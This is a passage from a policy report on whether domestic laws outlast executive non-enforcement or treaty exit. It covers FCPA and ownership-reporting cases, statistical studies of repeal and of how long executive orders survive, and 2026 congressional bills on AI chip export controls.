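Limitation periods deter only those who expect a future government to enforce the law. If the next president has the same priorities, old violations will still go unprosecuted, and a pardon could remove criminal liability. Limitation periods also work better for bribery, where an old payment can be prosecuted years later, than for reporting duties. A company that filed no ownership report after March 2025 was following the rule then in force, so a later government would have little to punish.

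### Who else can apply the law

Some companies seem to have kept their anti-bribery programmes. In the Just Security article, compliance officers say they regard corruption as a tax on their business, and several mention the five-year limitation period. A lawyer quoted by Corporate Compliance Insights said that many hotline complaints raise issues that are not purely about bribery, so firms have a strong incentive to investigate them anyway. In Koh's terms, some of this is compliance rather than obedience, because managers who cite the limitation period are still thinking about the risk of prosecution.

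This evidence is anecdotal, and as the Just Security article concedes, companies that employ compliance officers were never the main worry. A better sign would be whether firms keep reporting their own offences. Two of the three corporate settlements in 2025 came from reports companies had made in earlier years, so if firms have stopped reporting, the effect will appear only in settlements over the next few years.

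States can sometimes step in under their own laws. Paul, Weiss describes California's attorney general as taking a larger role in response to a perceived gap in federal enforcement. In April 2025 he told businesses that violating the FCPA could also violate the state's unfair competition law. But a state law that relies on a federal one can be weakened along with it. New York's ownership-reporting law borrowed its definition of a reporting company from the Corporate Transparency Act, so when the Treasury exempted domestic companies, New York's law also came to cover only foreign ones. Writing out the definition in the state law would have prevented this.

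Foreign prosecutors are harder for a president to stop. Britain, France and Switzerland formed a joint anti-corruption task force in March 2025, and Kozlov (2026), in *Obstacles to Europe's Emerging Role in Global Anti-Corruption Enforcement*, sees a European commitment to anti-corruption norms even without the United States. In May 2026 the defence company Ultra Electronics agreed to pay £10 million in fines, plus costs, to settle a British case about bribery in Oman and Algeria. An American company with business in Britain can face charges there for bribes paid elsewhere. This foreign enforcement would partly survive an American exit, because the other parties would still have a duty to prosecute. But it suits cross-border crimes, and would not help if an American chemical plant stopped filing reports.

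Private suits are potentially the strongest substitute for government enforcement, but Congress has to provide for them. Courts have held that the FCPA gives private parties no right to sue. The AIM Act on refrigerant gases, by contrast, incorporates the Clean Air Act's citizen-suit provision, which lets people sue companies that break the rules and sue the EPA if it fails to perform a mandatory duty. Plaintiffs must still show that the breach harms them personally, which a neighbour of a polluting plant can often do but a citizen who merely dislikes anonymous shell companies cannot.

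Courts can also order officials to perform a specific duty. Congress had required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide within a few years whether to license a nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The Obama administration opposed the project, and the commission stopped work with about $11 million unspent. A federal appeals court ordered it to resume in *In re Aiken County* (2013). Judge Kavanaugh wrote that a president may not ignore a statutory mandate merely because he disagrees with it, but distinguished this from the president's freedom not to prosecute. The commission then finished its safety report, leaving little of the money. Congress provided no more, so the commission never made a licensing decision.

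### What made non-enforcement easy

The four laws differ in how the executive weakened them and in what a later government would need to do to restore them.

| Law | What the executive did | Who else could enforce the federal law | What a later administration would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign Corrupt Practices Act | Paused new cases, then narrowed them by memo | No private party or state | Issue new guidelines and rehire specialist staff |
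| Corporate Transparency Act | Exempted domestic companies by rule | Nobody, since the duty has gone | Write a new rule and collect the reports again |
| TikTok law | Ordered the attorney general not to act | Nobody | Challenge the 2026 sale, or sue over 2025 within the limitation period |
| Migratory Bird Treaty Act | Reinterpreted the ban | Nobody directly, though groups and states could challenge the interpretation | Issue a new interpretation |

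Precise wording alone did not protect a law. The TikTok law was the most specific of the four and even named the company, yet the administration suspended it for a year. The president had more difficulty getting companies to trust his promise not to enforce it, partly because the penalty was enormous. An implementing act with small fines, such as the chemical weapons act's limit of $5,000 for failing to file a report, would give a company much less reason to worry that the next administration would enforce it.

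The common weakness of these laws was that only the federal government could enforce them, and the chemical weapons crime shares it. Congress could let injured competitors or neighbours sue over some breaches, and give officials specific duties with deadlines instead of a general instruction to enforce the law. Such duties would work better for publishing a rule or completing a review than for inspections and prosecutions, which require judgement about where to look.

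Deleting the ownership records may matter most in the long run. A new president could reverse a memo in a day, but could not restore a destroyed database without asking millions of companies to file again. Federal law generally requires agencies to get the National Archives' approval before destroying records, and Pycraft reports a request that would allow the disposal of the filed ownership reports. Congress could guard against this by requiring an agency to keep the records it has collected for a fixed number of years, even if it stops collecting new ones.

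## What statistical studies show

The cases so far show what a government can do to an implementing law, but not how often governments do it. Some statistical studies measure how long American statutes and executive orders last, and others test whether a domestic law changes what officials do. Nobody appears to have tracked officials' conduct across many countries after their governments left treaties, so these studies provide only indirect evidence about lock-in.

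### How often Congress repeals major laws

The political scientist Jordan Ragusa took Mayhew's list of landmark American laws from 1951 to 2006 and searched for later acts that formally repealed any part of them. In LegBranch's *The Likelihood of "Repealing Health Care"*, a summary written around the 2010 midterm elections, he reported that the estimated risk of repeal rises for about ten years after enactment and then falls steadily. Divided party control lowers the risk by 25 per cent, and it is 20 per cent lower if the party that passed the law still controls at least one chamber. Both reductions fit the argument that a law is harder to repeal when more people have to agree.

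Ragusa counted a law as repealed if Congress removed even one provision, which makes long laws look easy to repeal. He applied his model to the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, which he guessed had 1,300 provisions. He estimated a 52 per cent chance of some repeal in the next two-year Congress if Republicans won only the House in 2010, which they did. In 2011 Congress repealed a rule about tax forms that he had mentioned as a candidate, but the Act itself is still in force.

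If each of the 1,300 provisions faced the same independent risk, a 52 per cent chance of losing at least one in each Congress would mean a 0.06 per cent risk for each provision. Over twenty years (ten Congresses), the Act would be almost certain to lose at least one provision, yet any given provision would have a better than 99 per cent chance of surviving. In practice the risks are not equal, because opponents target the provisions they dislike most. But the calculation shows why Ragusa's figures are little help in predicting whether Congress would repeal the central ban in an implementing act.

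Larger repeals are uncommon. In *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, Ragusa and Birkhead counted 89 major ones between 1877 and 2012, or about two every three years. The count alone doesn't give the chance that a given major law is repealed in a year, because that also depends on how many major laws were in force. In their statistical model, described in LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?*, repeal was more likely after voters removed the coalition that had passed the law, and less likely when the House and Senate were further apart.

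Congress can also weaken a law by amending it. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, argued that the chance of amendment depends partly on politics at the time of enactment, especially divided government and disagreement between the two chambers. They also expected complex laws to change more often, because legislators cannot foresee how such laws will work. Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) similarly studied how politics at a federal programme's creation and afterwards affected its survival. A programme can end while its statute remains in force, as the Yucca Mountain project did when it lost funding, so counting only repeals would understate how often policies end.

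Few implementing acts are landmark laws, and most voters have never heard of the chemical weapons act. Obscurity could protect such an act because politicians gain little by promising to repeal it, but it could also leave the act without defenders if a president wanted it gone. The studies of landmark laws cannot show which effect is stronger.

### How long executive orders last

Executive orders last longer than people tend to think. According to the manuscript *Between Two Fires*, half of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013 were never altered. Presidents later revoked 31 per cent, amended 21 per cent and superseded 9 per cent, with some orders falling into more than one of these groups.

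The 31 per cent figure implies a revocation risk of about 1.2 per cent a year, assuming that presidents issued orders at an even pace over those 65 years and that every order faced the same risk each year. Presidents actually issued more orders in the earlier decades, and those orders had longer to be revoked, so the true average is probably a little lower.

But that average covers many years in which the president had no objection to an order. The rate is higher after a change of party. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's 364 orders (about 7 per cent) in his first year. Obama revoked nine of Bush's 291 (3 per cent) in 2009, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's 276 (4 per cent) on taking office in 2017. Trump moved much faster on his return, revoking 78 of President Biden's orders and memoranda on his first day in January 2025.

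Many executive orders also survive because nobody cares about them any more. In 1986 President Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once, all of which the White House described as obsolete or inactive. A study that counts orders on the books would have wrongly recorded these as durable policy for the years they sat unused, and then as reversed policy after 1986.

Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, examined executive orders from 1937 to 2013 and found that presidents were more likely to revoke those they disagreed with ideologically. *Between Two Fires* adds that presidents alter fewer orders when public disapproval is high or when they face a hostile or united Congress, which can retaliate by cutting funds, holding hearings or delaying appointments. These constraints affected revocations more than amendments, most of which change little. Congress therefore gives even an executive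 order some protection, although a president can revoke one without a vote.

These figures cannot be compared directly with Ragusa's because they measure different risks. The Affordable Care Act's estimated 52 per cent risk per Congress is the risk of losing at least one of its 1,300 provisions, while the 1.2 per cent yearly risk for orders is the risk of losing the whole order. Comparing the two would misleadingly make orders look safer than statutes. A fair comparison would pair statutes and orders that set similar rules, and record when each rule stopped applying. Without such pairs, the data cannot show how much longer a rule lasts because Congress wrote it into law.

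In theory, the gap in durability between legislation and executive action may not always be large. *Persistent Unilateral Action* uses a formal model to challenge the common presumption that executive action is easier to reverse. As in the argument about Social Security, a policy created by executive order can strengthen its own supporters. A group too weak to win a vote in Congress may get help from a sympathetic president, grow stronger as a result, and then face less opposition when it defends the policy.

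Some actions also cannot be undone, whatever legal form they took. In 2015 Obama ordered local police forces to return certain surplus military equipment, including tracked armoured vehicles, and the authorities destroyed much of it. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but the destroyed equipment was already gone. Similarly, the United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2023, so a president who left the Chemical Weapons Convention would have to build new ones to return to the old policy. That obstacle comes from the destruction of the stockpile rather than from the implementing act.

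### What a yearly risk adds up to

A small yearly risk of repeal compounds over time. If a law has a 1 per cent chance of repeal each year, its chance of surviving 20 years is 0.99^20, or about 82 per cent. At 10 per cent a year, its chance of surviving that long is about 12 per cent. The table repeats the calculation with two rates for executive orders.

| Yearly risk | Source of the rate | Still standing after 10 years | Still standing after 20 years |
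|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Illustration | 90% | 82% |
| 1.2% | Rough average for executive orders, 1949–2013 | 89% | 79% |
| 7% | Bush's first-year revocations of Clinton's orders, if repeated every year | 48% | 23% |
| 10% | Illustration | 35% | 12% |

The row for 7 per cent overstates reversals, because new presidents make most of their reversals early on and the White House does not change parties every year. Ragusa's estimates can also be put on this scale. If divided government cut a 10 per cent yearly risk by a quarter, 21 per cent of laws would survive 20 years instead of 12 per cent. That is a useful gain, but much smaller than the one that might come from having an indifferent president instead of a hostile one.

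For treaty exits, the bigger problem is that an average doesn't show when the risk occurs. Suppose a law faces a 0.5 per cent risk in each of 19 quiet years and a 10 per cent risk in one year when a hostile government is in power. Its chance of surviving all 20 years is about 82 per cent, the same as if the risk were 1 per cent every year. But a president who has just left a treaty has shown that he objects to it, so the year of an exit is likely to be the dangerous one. In this example, relying on the average would underestimate that year's risk by a factor of ten.

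Survival rates measure only whether a law has been repealed, so the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act would count as a complete success in any study of repeals.

### Whether a domestic law changes what officials do

The best statistical evidence that implementing laws affect enforcement comes from Berlin and Dancy's *The Difference Law Makes* (2017). They asked whether new democracies were more likely to prosecute officials of the old regime if the country already had a domestic law against genocide or crimes against humanity. They covered 100 countries that moved towards democracy, or gained independence from an autocratic state, between 1970 and 2010. Their data included 548 prosecutions for abuses committed before the transition, and 358 verdicts.

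Berlin and Dancy estimated from their model that countries with such a law in place before the transition started an average of 0.51 prosecutions a year, 2.8 times the 0.18 in countries without one. They also reached 2.25 times as many verdicts. These estimates are imprecise. The standard errors imply a plausible range of roughly 1.4 to 5.9 times as many prosecutions, and the range for verdicts begins just above no effect. Berlin and Dancy also estimated that the laws roughly doubled the odds of a first prosecution in a given year, but that result was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.08).

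They attribute the effect to the legal obstacles that a specific law removes. Without such a law, prosecutors can charge former officials with ordinary crimes such as murder, but time limits or an amnesty may block the case. Bulgaria's supreme court ruled that the time limit for prosecuting Communist-era killings as murder had expired. A new government can also pass an atrocity law and apply it to past crimes, but courts often refuse to punish people under a law that did not exist when they acted. Uruguay's Supreme Court struck down such a law in 2013, two years after the legislature passed it.

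Guatemalan prosecutors were able to charge Efraín Ríos Montt, a former head of state, with genocide and crimes against humanity because the country's military-era criminal code of 1973 included both crimes and the 1996 amnesty did not cover them. The legislators who modernised the code in 1973 probably did not expect it to be used this way.

Some statistical evidence supports this explanation. Laws passed after a transition had no clear effect on prosecutions of the old regime, as one would expect if courts object to retroactive punishment. This support is limited, however, because the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect. Berlin and Dancy also considered whether atrocity laws work by encouraging victims' groups to demand justice. If so, the laws should have mattered more in countries with more active international organisations, but they found no sign of that.

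In the study, as can happen after a treaty exit, a statute passed by one government stayed in force until another government with different aims used it. The same thing happened in the Philippines when it surrendered Duterte. But the countries in the study had not left a treaty, and their new governments were usually more willing to punish abuses than the old ones. When an executive withdraws from a treaty, the government is normally becoming less willing to punish them. The results therefore support the claim that a statute helps willing officials, but they do not test whether it restrains unwilling ones.

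Berlin and Dancy also did not test whether the laws deterred abuses. They present their results as a challenge to earlier studies that found formal legal provisions did little to protect human rights. Both findings could be right, because a ban on torture works only if the police obey it or somebody punishes them, but a prosecutor can still use an old criminal law thirty years after officials ignored it.

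Lupu (2015) examined conduct more directly and found that human rights agreements improved governments' practices more in countries with more legislative veto players. This suggests that legislators who can block an executive help hold governments to their international promises. Like Berlin and Dancy, however, Lupu did not study governments that had left the agreements, and countries with strong legislatures differ from others in many ways that could also restrain repression.

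### States that might have complied anyway

By July 2025, 166 states had reported laws implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention. They make up 86 per cent of its members, but only 67 per cent of members had laws covering all the initial measures. Berlin and Dancy find that 125 of 147 parties to the Genocide Convention, or 85 per cent, have a domestic law that allows courts to prosecute genocide, though half of the countries that legislated after joining took 16 years or more.

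Governments choose whether to legislate, and those that take a treaty seriously are more likely to do so. Because of this selection problem, comparing the conduct of the 166 states with that of the other 27 can be badly misleading about the effect of the laws.

In a hypothetical group of 100 states, half are willing to follow a treaty and half are reluctant. Forty of the willing states and 10 of the reluctant ones pass a statute. The statute has no effect in this example, so 90 per cent of willing states and 30 per cent of reluctant states comply whether or not they have one.

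| | States with a statute | States without a statute |
|---|---|---|
| Willing states that comply | 36 of 40 | 9 of 10 |
| Reluctant states that comply | 3 of 10 | 12 of 40 |
| All states that comply | 39 of 50 (78%) | 21 of 50 (42%) |

States with an implementing statute comply far more often, although the statute itself has no effect on compliance. The gap disappears among states equally willing to comply. Researchers cannot observe willingness, so they have to rely on signs of it.

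Berlin and Dancy used matching to compare countries with and without atrocity laws. They grouped observations by level of democracy, the number of international non-governmental organisations in the country, ICC membership, and how many neighbours had recently adopted new criminal codes. They then weighted the data to make the two groups of countries more alike on these measures, and controlled for other differences, including the earlier regime's human rights record.

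They also argued, without relying on matching, that many repressive governments adopted atrocity laws while modernising their whole criminal code, as Guatemala did, and not because they wanted to punish atrocities. If so, these governments adopted the laws almost by accident. This argument is persuasive but leaves some doubt, because a country able to rewrite its entire criminal code may also have had better-trained lawyers and prosecutors, who could have brought more cases later even without the atrocity provisions.

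Selection bias would be worse in a study of exits, because governments tend to leave treaties whose duties they dislike. That same dislike might also lead a government to behave worse after leaving, which could make the implementing law look weaker than it was. The law could also look stronger than it was if a government left mainly as a gesture and kept following the treaty's rules.

A good study would measure the same conduct for several years before and after each exit, and compare states that kept an implementing law with similar states that had none. For criminal laws, the measure might be the share of reported offences that led to a charge. For export controls, it might be the share of risky applications that officials refused. Researchers would also need to separate governments that left because they opposed the rule from those that left over a dispute with the treaty's organisation.

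Researchers have few treaty exits to study, and some of the most important treaties have had none. For example, no state had left the Chemical Weapons Convention by July 2025. Data on a state's behavior can also become scarce after it leaves, because treaty bodies collect much of this information. An implementing act could reduce this problem by requiring the government to publish the same data domestically while the act remains in force.

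## AI chip controls in Congress

American rules on AI chips and on the training of large AI models have mostly come from the executive branch, and since 2023 presidents have dropped or reversed several of them within months. Congress is now close to putting some chip controls into the annual defence bill. These controls are meant to keep the United States ahead of China and do not implement a treaty. They are evidence of how well Congress can write a durable rule about AI hardware, but not of whether such a rule would preserve a restraint agreed with a rival.

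### Rules without a statute behind them

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the government when they trained an AI model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each averaging 40 per cent of a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, would reach that threshold in about 29 days. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents collect information from industry. The Commerce Department proposed a regulation to make the reports quarterly, but had not finished it when Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. Trump revoked the order that day, and did not need Congress's approval because Congress had never voted on the threshold.

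The AI Diffusion Rule lasted about four months. The Commerce Department issued it in January 2025, in the last days of Biden's term. Close allies could buy advanced chips with few limits, most other countries faced caps on the computing power they could import, and countries under an American arms embargo, including China, could buy almost nothing. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule, but on 13 May Commerce announced that it would rescind it and told its officials not to enforce it. Commerce could drop the rule as easily as it had adopted it because the Export Control Reform Act lets the department write such rules without the usual public comment.

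The controls on chips for China lasted longer, but their content changed with the president's views. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had designed its H20 chip to fall just below the American limits. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, recounts that the Trump administration announced a ban on H20 sales to China in April 2025 and reversed it a few months later. That December it said it would also allow sales of the much more powerful H200 and a comparable chip from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival.

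Commerce carried out the December decision with a rule in January 2026. Under the rule, officials who had previously refused licences for these chips by default had to decide case by case. The rule also capped shipments of each chip to China at half of that chip's American sales. According to Khawam, China could still have acquired nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice what its own factories were expected to make that year. Exporters had to certify, among other things, that their customers screened out the Chinese military. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, doubted that anyone could verify this, because a buyer can redirect chips once they are inside China.

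The looser rule did not lead to a large increase in sales. Beijing told its technology companies to pause their H200 orders, then later gave conditional approvals, reportedly requiring the companies to buy Chinese chips as well. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, though less advanced chips brought in $2.4 billion there last quarter. American law sets only the maximum that can be sold, and Beijing has its own reasons for keeping purchases below it.

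### What the AI OVERWATCH Act would fix

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025. His committee approved it 42 to 2 on 21 January 2026. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a Senate version on 30 April with two more senators from each party.

The Senate text of the U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) adds technical thresholds to the Export Control Reform Act. The main measure is total processing performance, which is roughly the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H200 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800.

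The bill sorts chips into two tiers. A chip is "covered" if it scores 4,800 or more, meets one of several lower score thresholds and has a high density of processing power, or moves data fast enough. Commerce can license a covered chip for China only after notifying Congress. A chip is "restricted" if it scores 21,000 or more, or has a very high density of processing power. Commerce must refuse every licence for a restricted chip.

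A covered chip also counts as restricted if it meets one of the processing thresholds and first went on sale after 1 January 2026. This clause is there to stop companies from designing new products to sit just under the higher limit, as Nvidia did with the H20. Nvidia's published specifications give these results:

| Chip | Approximate score | Treatment under the April 2026 Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
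| H20 | 2,370 | Covered, because its memory is fast: notice to Congress before any licence |
| H200 | 15,800 | Covered: notice to Congress before any licence |
| B200, from the newer Blackwell generation | 36,000 | Restricted: no licence |
| A hypothetical chip as fast as the H200, first sold in 2027 | 15,800 | Restricted, because of its launch date: no licence |

The rules apply to sales to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and to companies anywhere whose parent is based in one of them. The Secretary of State can add other countries under an American arms embargo. A list written into a bill can quickly go out of date. Mast's original bill also named "the Maduro regime of Venezuela", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*. The version his committee approved five weeks later did not.

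The Senate bill contains no waiver or expiry date, but it gives the executive some control over how long its freeze on chip licences lasts. It would cancel existing licences for covered chips and make Commerce refuse new ones until 14 days after the department sends Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". The bill sets no deadline for the strategy, so an administration could write it in a few weeks to resume H200 sales, or prolong the freeze by never finishing it.

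The thresholds stay fixed for 24 months after Congress receives the strategy. If Commerce submitted it on 31 January 2027, officials could not change the thresholds until 31 January 2029, eleven days after Trump's term ends. After that, officials could change the thresholds if they found no harm to national security, consulted two congressional committees 30 days ahead, updated the strategy and won a majority vote of a committee of officials from several departments. All those officials work for the president, and the two congressional committees could object but could not stop the change. So after two years the fixed thresholds would become a delegated list with a slower procedure for changes.

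The bill would also loosen some rules. American companies that met security and ownership standards could send covered chips to their own data centres in most countries without a licence, if they kept more than half of their processing power in the United States. Khawam names Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle as likely beneficiaries. If this part becomes law, it would give large companies something to lose from repeal, which the chemical weapons act never did.

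### The 30-day review

Before approving a licence for a covered chip, Commerce would have to send two congressional committees the application and the proposed licence. It would also have to certify that the buyer will not help a hostile military or intelligence service, and that the sale will not leave American customers short of chips, reduce the American lead in computing power or harm national security. It would then have to wait 30 days before issuing the licence, or 60 if it gave notice between 10 July and 7 September, when Congress usually takes its summer break.

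This procedure comes from the Arms Export Control Act, which has governed major weapons sales since 1976. The House version adds that Congress may block a licence by passing a joint resolution of disapproval within the 30 days. Under *INS v. Chadha*, the resolution must go to the president, whose department proposed the licence. The president would presumably veto it, and 34 senators could then let the sale proceed by voting against an override.

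The timing also favours the president. Even if both houses acted quickly and passed a resolution on the twentieth day after notice, the president would have ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. He could wait until the last day and veto it just as the review period ends, and Commerce could then issue the licence before Congress had time to vote on an override. The 2017 Russia sanctions law adds ten days after a veto for this reason. Without a similar clause, chips could reach China while Congress was still deciding, and a later vote could not recover them.

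Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval against weapons sales under the 1976 law, and none has blocked a sale, according to Khawam. He argues that the real oversight happens earlier and informally. The State Department usually shows committees a proposed sale 20 to 40 days before the formal notice, and generally waits if a senior member places a "hold" on it. This lets the executive avoid a public fight and gets Congress answers without a floor vote. But no law makes a hold binding, and in February 2025 the administration went ahead with $8 billion in arms sales to Israel despite a hold.

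Chip sales would be a harder case, because the administration opposes the policy behind the bill and would have less reason to cooperate. The review could still have some effect, because it would force the government to name the buyer and the number of chips in each licence, and a company might not want its order debated in the Senate. But a president who thought the sale worthwhile could accept the political damage.

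The April Senate text requires the notice and the waiting period but sets out no procedure for a resolution. Congress can always pass a law, but without rules that guarantee a quick vote, a minority of senators could use up the 30 days in debate.

### Tracking chips, and the machines that make them

The Chip Security Act addresses chip smuggling. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Under the Act, according to Faisal, the Commerce Department would have to impose either location tracking or inventory monitoring on exports of advanced AI chips. A version that a member filed with the House Rules Committee in June 2026 gave the department a year to impose the requirement and called for recommendations on allowing exports of chips with these safeguards to more countries.

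Congress would set the duty and the deadline and let Commerce choose the technology. A court could enforce a deadline more easily than a general instruction to prevent smuggling, though somebody would still need standing to sue. Companies may also build some of the required systems before any law takes effect, and would then have less to gain from repeal. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require foreign firms that rent out its chips to adopt software that can track processors for American audits.

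The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the equipment used to make advanced chips, and give partner governments 150 days to align their own export controls. Much of that equipment comes from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Faisal reports that an earlier draft banned all servicing of restricted machines in China, but negotiators changed it, and the current draft lets companies service them with American permission. China accounts for about 20 per cent of ASML's revenue this year, so the company and the Dutch government have good reason to ask for that permission often.

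All three acts concern hardware, and none of them would restore the 2023 duty to report large training runs.

### Where the defence bill stands

Congress has passed a defence authorisation act every year for more than half a century, so members often attach measures that might not pass alone. Supporters of chip controls tried this in 2025 with the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. It passed the Senate, but negotiators dropped it from the final bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it.

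The measures have got further in 2026. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported on 15 July that all three acts would be in a package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill. Later that month the House passed its own bill by 216 votes to 212, largely on party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October the Senate's version was still the one its Armed Services Committee had approved. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares that version with the House bill.

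Support in Congress for chip limits grew in November. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) quoted House Speaker Mike Johnson on a growing consensus for limits after a spying scandal. The last obstacle was Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls. He signalled his support for the first time on 3 December, Politico reported in a story relayed by Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

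By 4 December House and Senate leaders had agreed to include all three acts, according to Faisal, whose account draws partly on Bloomberg. Neither house had voted on the combined bill. The text of that bill, U.S. Congress' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. Press reports from the week before describe a version of the AI OVERWATCH Act that differs from the one Banks introduced in April. The reported version would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months and keep a 30-day window in which Congress could block licences for other advanced chips. It also addresses Chinese companies that rent time on advanced chips in foreign data centres, which the April bill did not.

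The words "at least" in those reports could mean two things. The ban might lapse after 18 months, in which case sales would become legal if nobody acts, unless Commerce's own regulations still forbid them. Or the ban might stay in place until Commerce uses a power to change it, as in the April bill.

The 18-month ban is meant to restrain Trump, but if he signed the bill at the end of December 2026, it would expire in late June 2028, almost seven months before his term ends. Under the April bill, he could have changed the thresholds before leaving office only if he submitted the strategy within about three weeks of signing. Supporters of the 18-month ban would have one regular chance to extend it, in the defence bill due in December 2027, and Trump could veto that bill.

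### The case for and against

The sponsors mainly argue that China has talented engineers but too few advanced chips, so selling it chips would remove its worst bottleneck. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a hawkish Washington think tank, adds that American companies already compete for scarce chips and should not have to wait behind customers in hostile countries. American Compass and two other conservative groups told House leaders that China is exploiting gaps in the current rules. Scissors and Wong (2026) argue in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China uses.

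Democrats have also worried that Trump would trade the controls away. Senate Democrats held a news conference to pressure him during his September meeting with Chinese leader Xi Jinping, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). A statutory ban would prevent a president from offering the best chips in negotiations. Its supporters want that limit, but it is the same loss of bargaining power that President Clinton complained about when he signed the Cuba embargo into law.

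As White House AI adviser, David Sacks argued that Chinese AI systems should run on American chips, because strict controls push China to build its own chips and cost American companies revenue. But Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 when Washington allowed them, which suggests that it intends to build a domestic chip industry whatever Washington sells. Some analysts think Beijing was only bargaining for better chips, in which case its refusals would be weak evidence of its long-term plans.

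Nvidia opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act early in the year. At the December hearing, Banks told Huang that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against the GAIN AI Act and accused him of now claiming to support it. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, still wants the chip measures out of the NDAA and argues that they would harm the American chip industry (Tiahrt 2026, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*). Beijing also denounced the July plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

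Sacks also publicly agreed with a social media post that called the bill an assault on presidential authority. This is a weak constitutional objection, because the Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce and the president controls exports only because Congress has delegated that power.

Khawam worries that a flat ban reflects one moment's view of the threat and then survives through inertia after the reasons for it have gone. That inertia also makes a statute useful for locking in a commitment. Khawam would prefer notice and review for every chip, with informal holds, because a process can adapt. The weakness of his proposal, as he acknowledges, is that it depends on an executive willing to cooperate.

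### How the designs compare with earlier controls

The table lists the terms of each act. The press reports from early December mention no waiver for any of them, but one may still exist.

| Act | What Congress fixes | What it leaves to officials | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH, April 2026 Senate bill | Chip thresholds, refusal of licences for the best chips, 30 days' notice for others | Licences for covered chips; changes to the thresholds after 24 months | None |
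| AI OVERWATCH, as the press reported it in early December 2026 | A ban on Blackwell-class chips, 30-day review of other sales | Licences for other chips | At least 18 months for the ban |
| Chip Security Act | A duty to require tracking or monitoring | The method | None reported |
| MATCH Act | Limits on chipmaking equipment, 150 days for allies to align | Permission to service machines in China | None reported |

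The ban on the best chips resembles the limits on travel to Cuba, which no president can loosen alone. The review of other chips resembles the 2017 Russia law, under which an easing of sanctions takes effect unless Congress has the votes to stop it. Based on how those two designs have worked, the ban should hold until it expires, and the review should rarely stop anything. Both of the reported concessions weakened a fixed rule. One gave the ban a time limit, and the other allowed servicing with official permission instead of prohibiting it. These concessions may have been needed to pass the bill, but they also return decisions to the executive.

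A fixed performance threshold automatically covers every faster chip, whereas the chemical schedules in the 1998 act list chemicals by name and miss any new poison until somebody adds it. But over time the threshold also covers ordinary chips, as today's best hardware becomes standard equipment, and pressure to loosen the rule would then grow each year. The Senate bill reduces this problem by leaving out chips that companies neither design nor market for data centres.

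Commercial satellites provide a precedent. In the defence act for 1999, Congress classed them as weapons and moved control of their export from the Commerce Department to the State Department, because it feared that China was gaining missile technology. The rule lasted fourteen years, despite long-running complaints from American manufacturers that it sent customers to European competitors. In another annual defence act, signed in January 2013, Congress gave the president back the power to reclassify satellites but kept the ban on exporting them to China.

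The satellite rule's main weakness was foreign competition, which the MATCH Act tries to address by bringing Dutch and Japanese suppliers under similar limits. For the chips themselves, the main competitor is China's own industry, led by Huawei. If Huawei caught up, a ban on American sales would cost Nvidia money without denying China much, and the case for repeal would be far stronger.

The bills do little about an executive that ignores them. The AI OVERWATCH Act would sit in the part of the Export Control Reform Act that exempts officials' decisions from most judicial review, so an outsider would struggle to challenge an unlawful licence in court. The exporter would have to decide whether to trust the licence. Apple and Google faced a similar choice over TikTok and waited more than three weeks for written assurances. A chipmaker that exported under a licence the statute forbade would risk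 prosecution by a later administration, with a maximum of 20 years in prison for wilful violations.

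## Could an act implementing an AI agreement be made to last?

No treaty yet limits how much computing power a developer may use to train an AI model. But researchers have drafted several agreements that call for domestic laws much like the chemical weapons act, with licences, registers, inspections and penalties for private companies. Those drafts, and the rules AI developers already face, give enough detail to assess how such an act would fare if a president left the agreement.

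### What the proposals ask of domestic law

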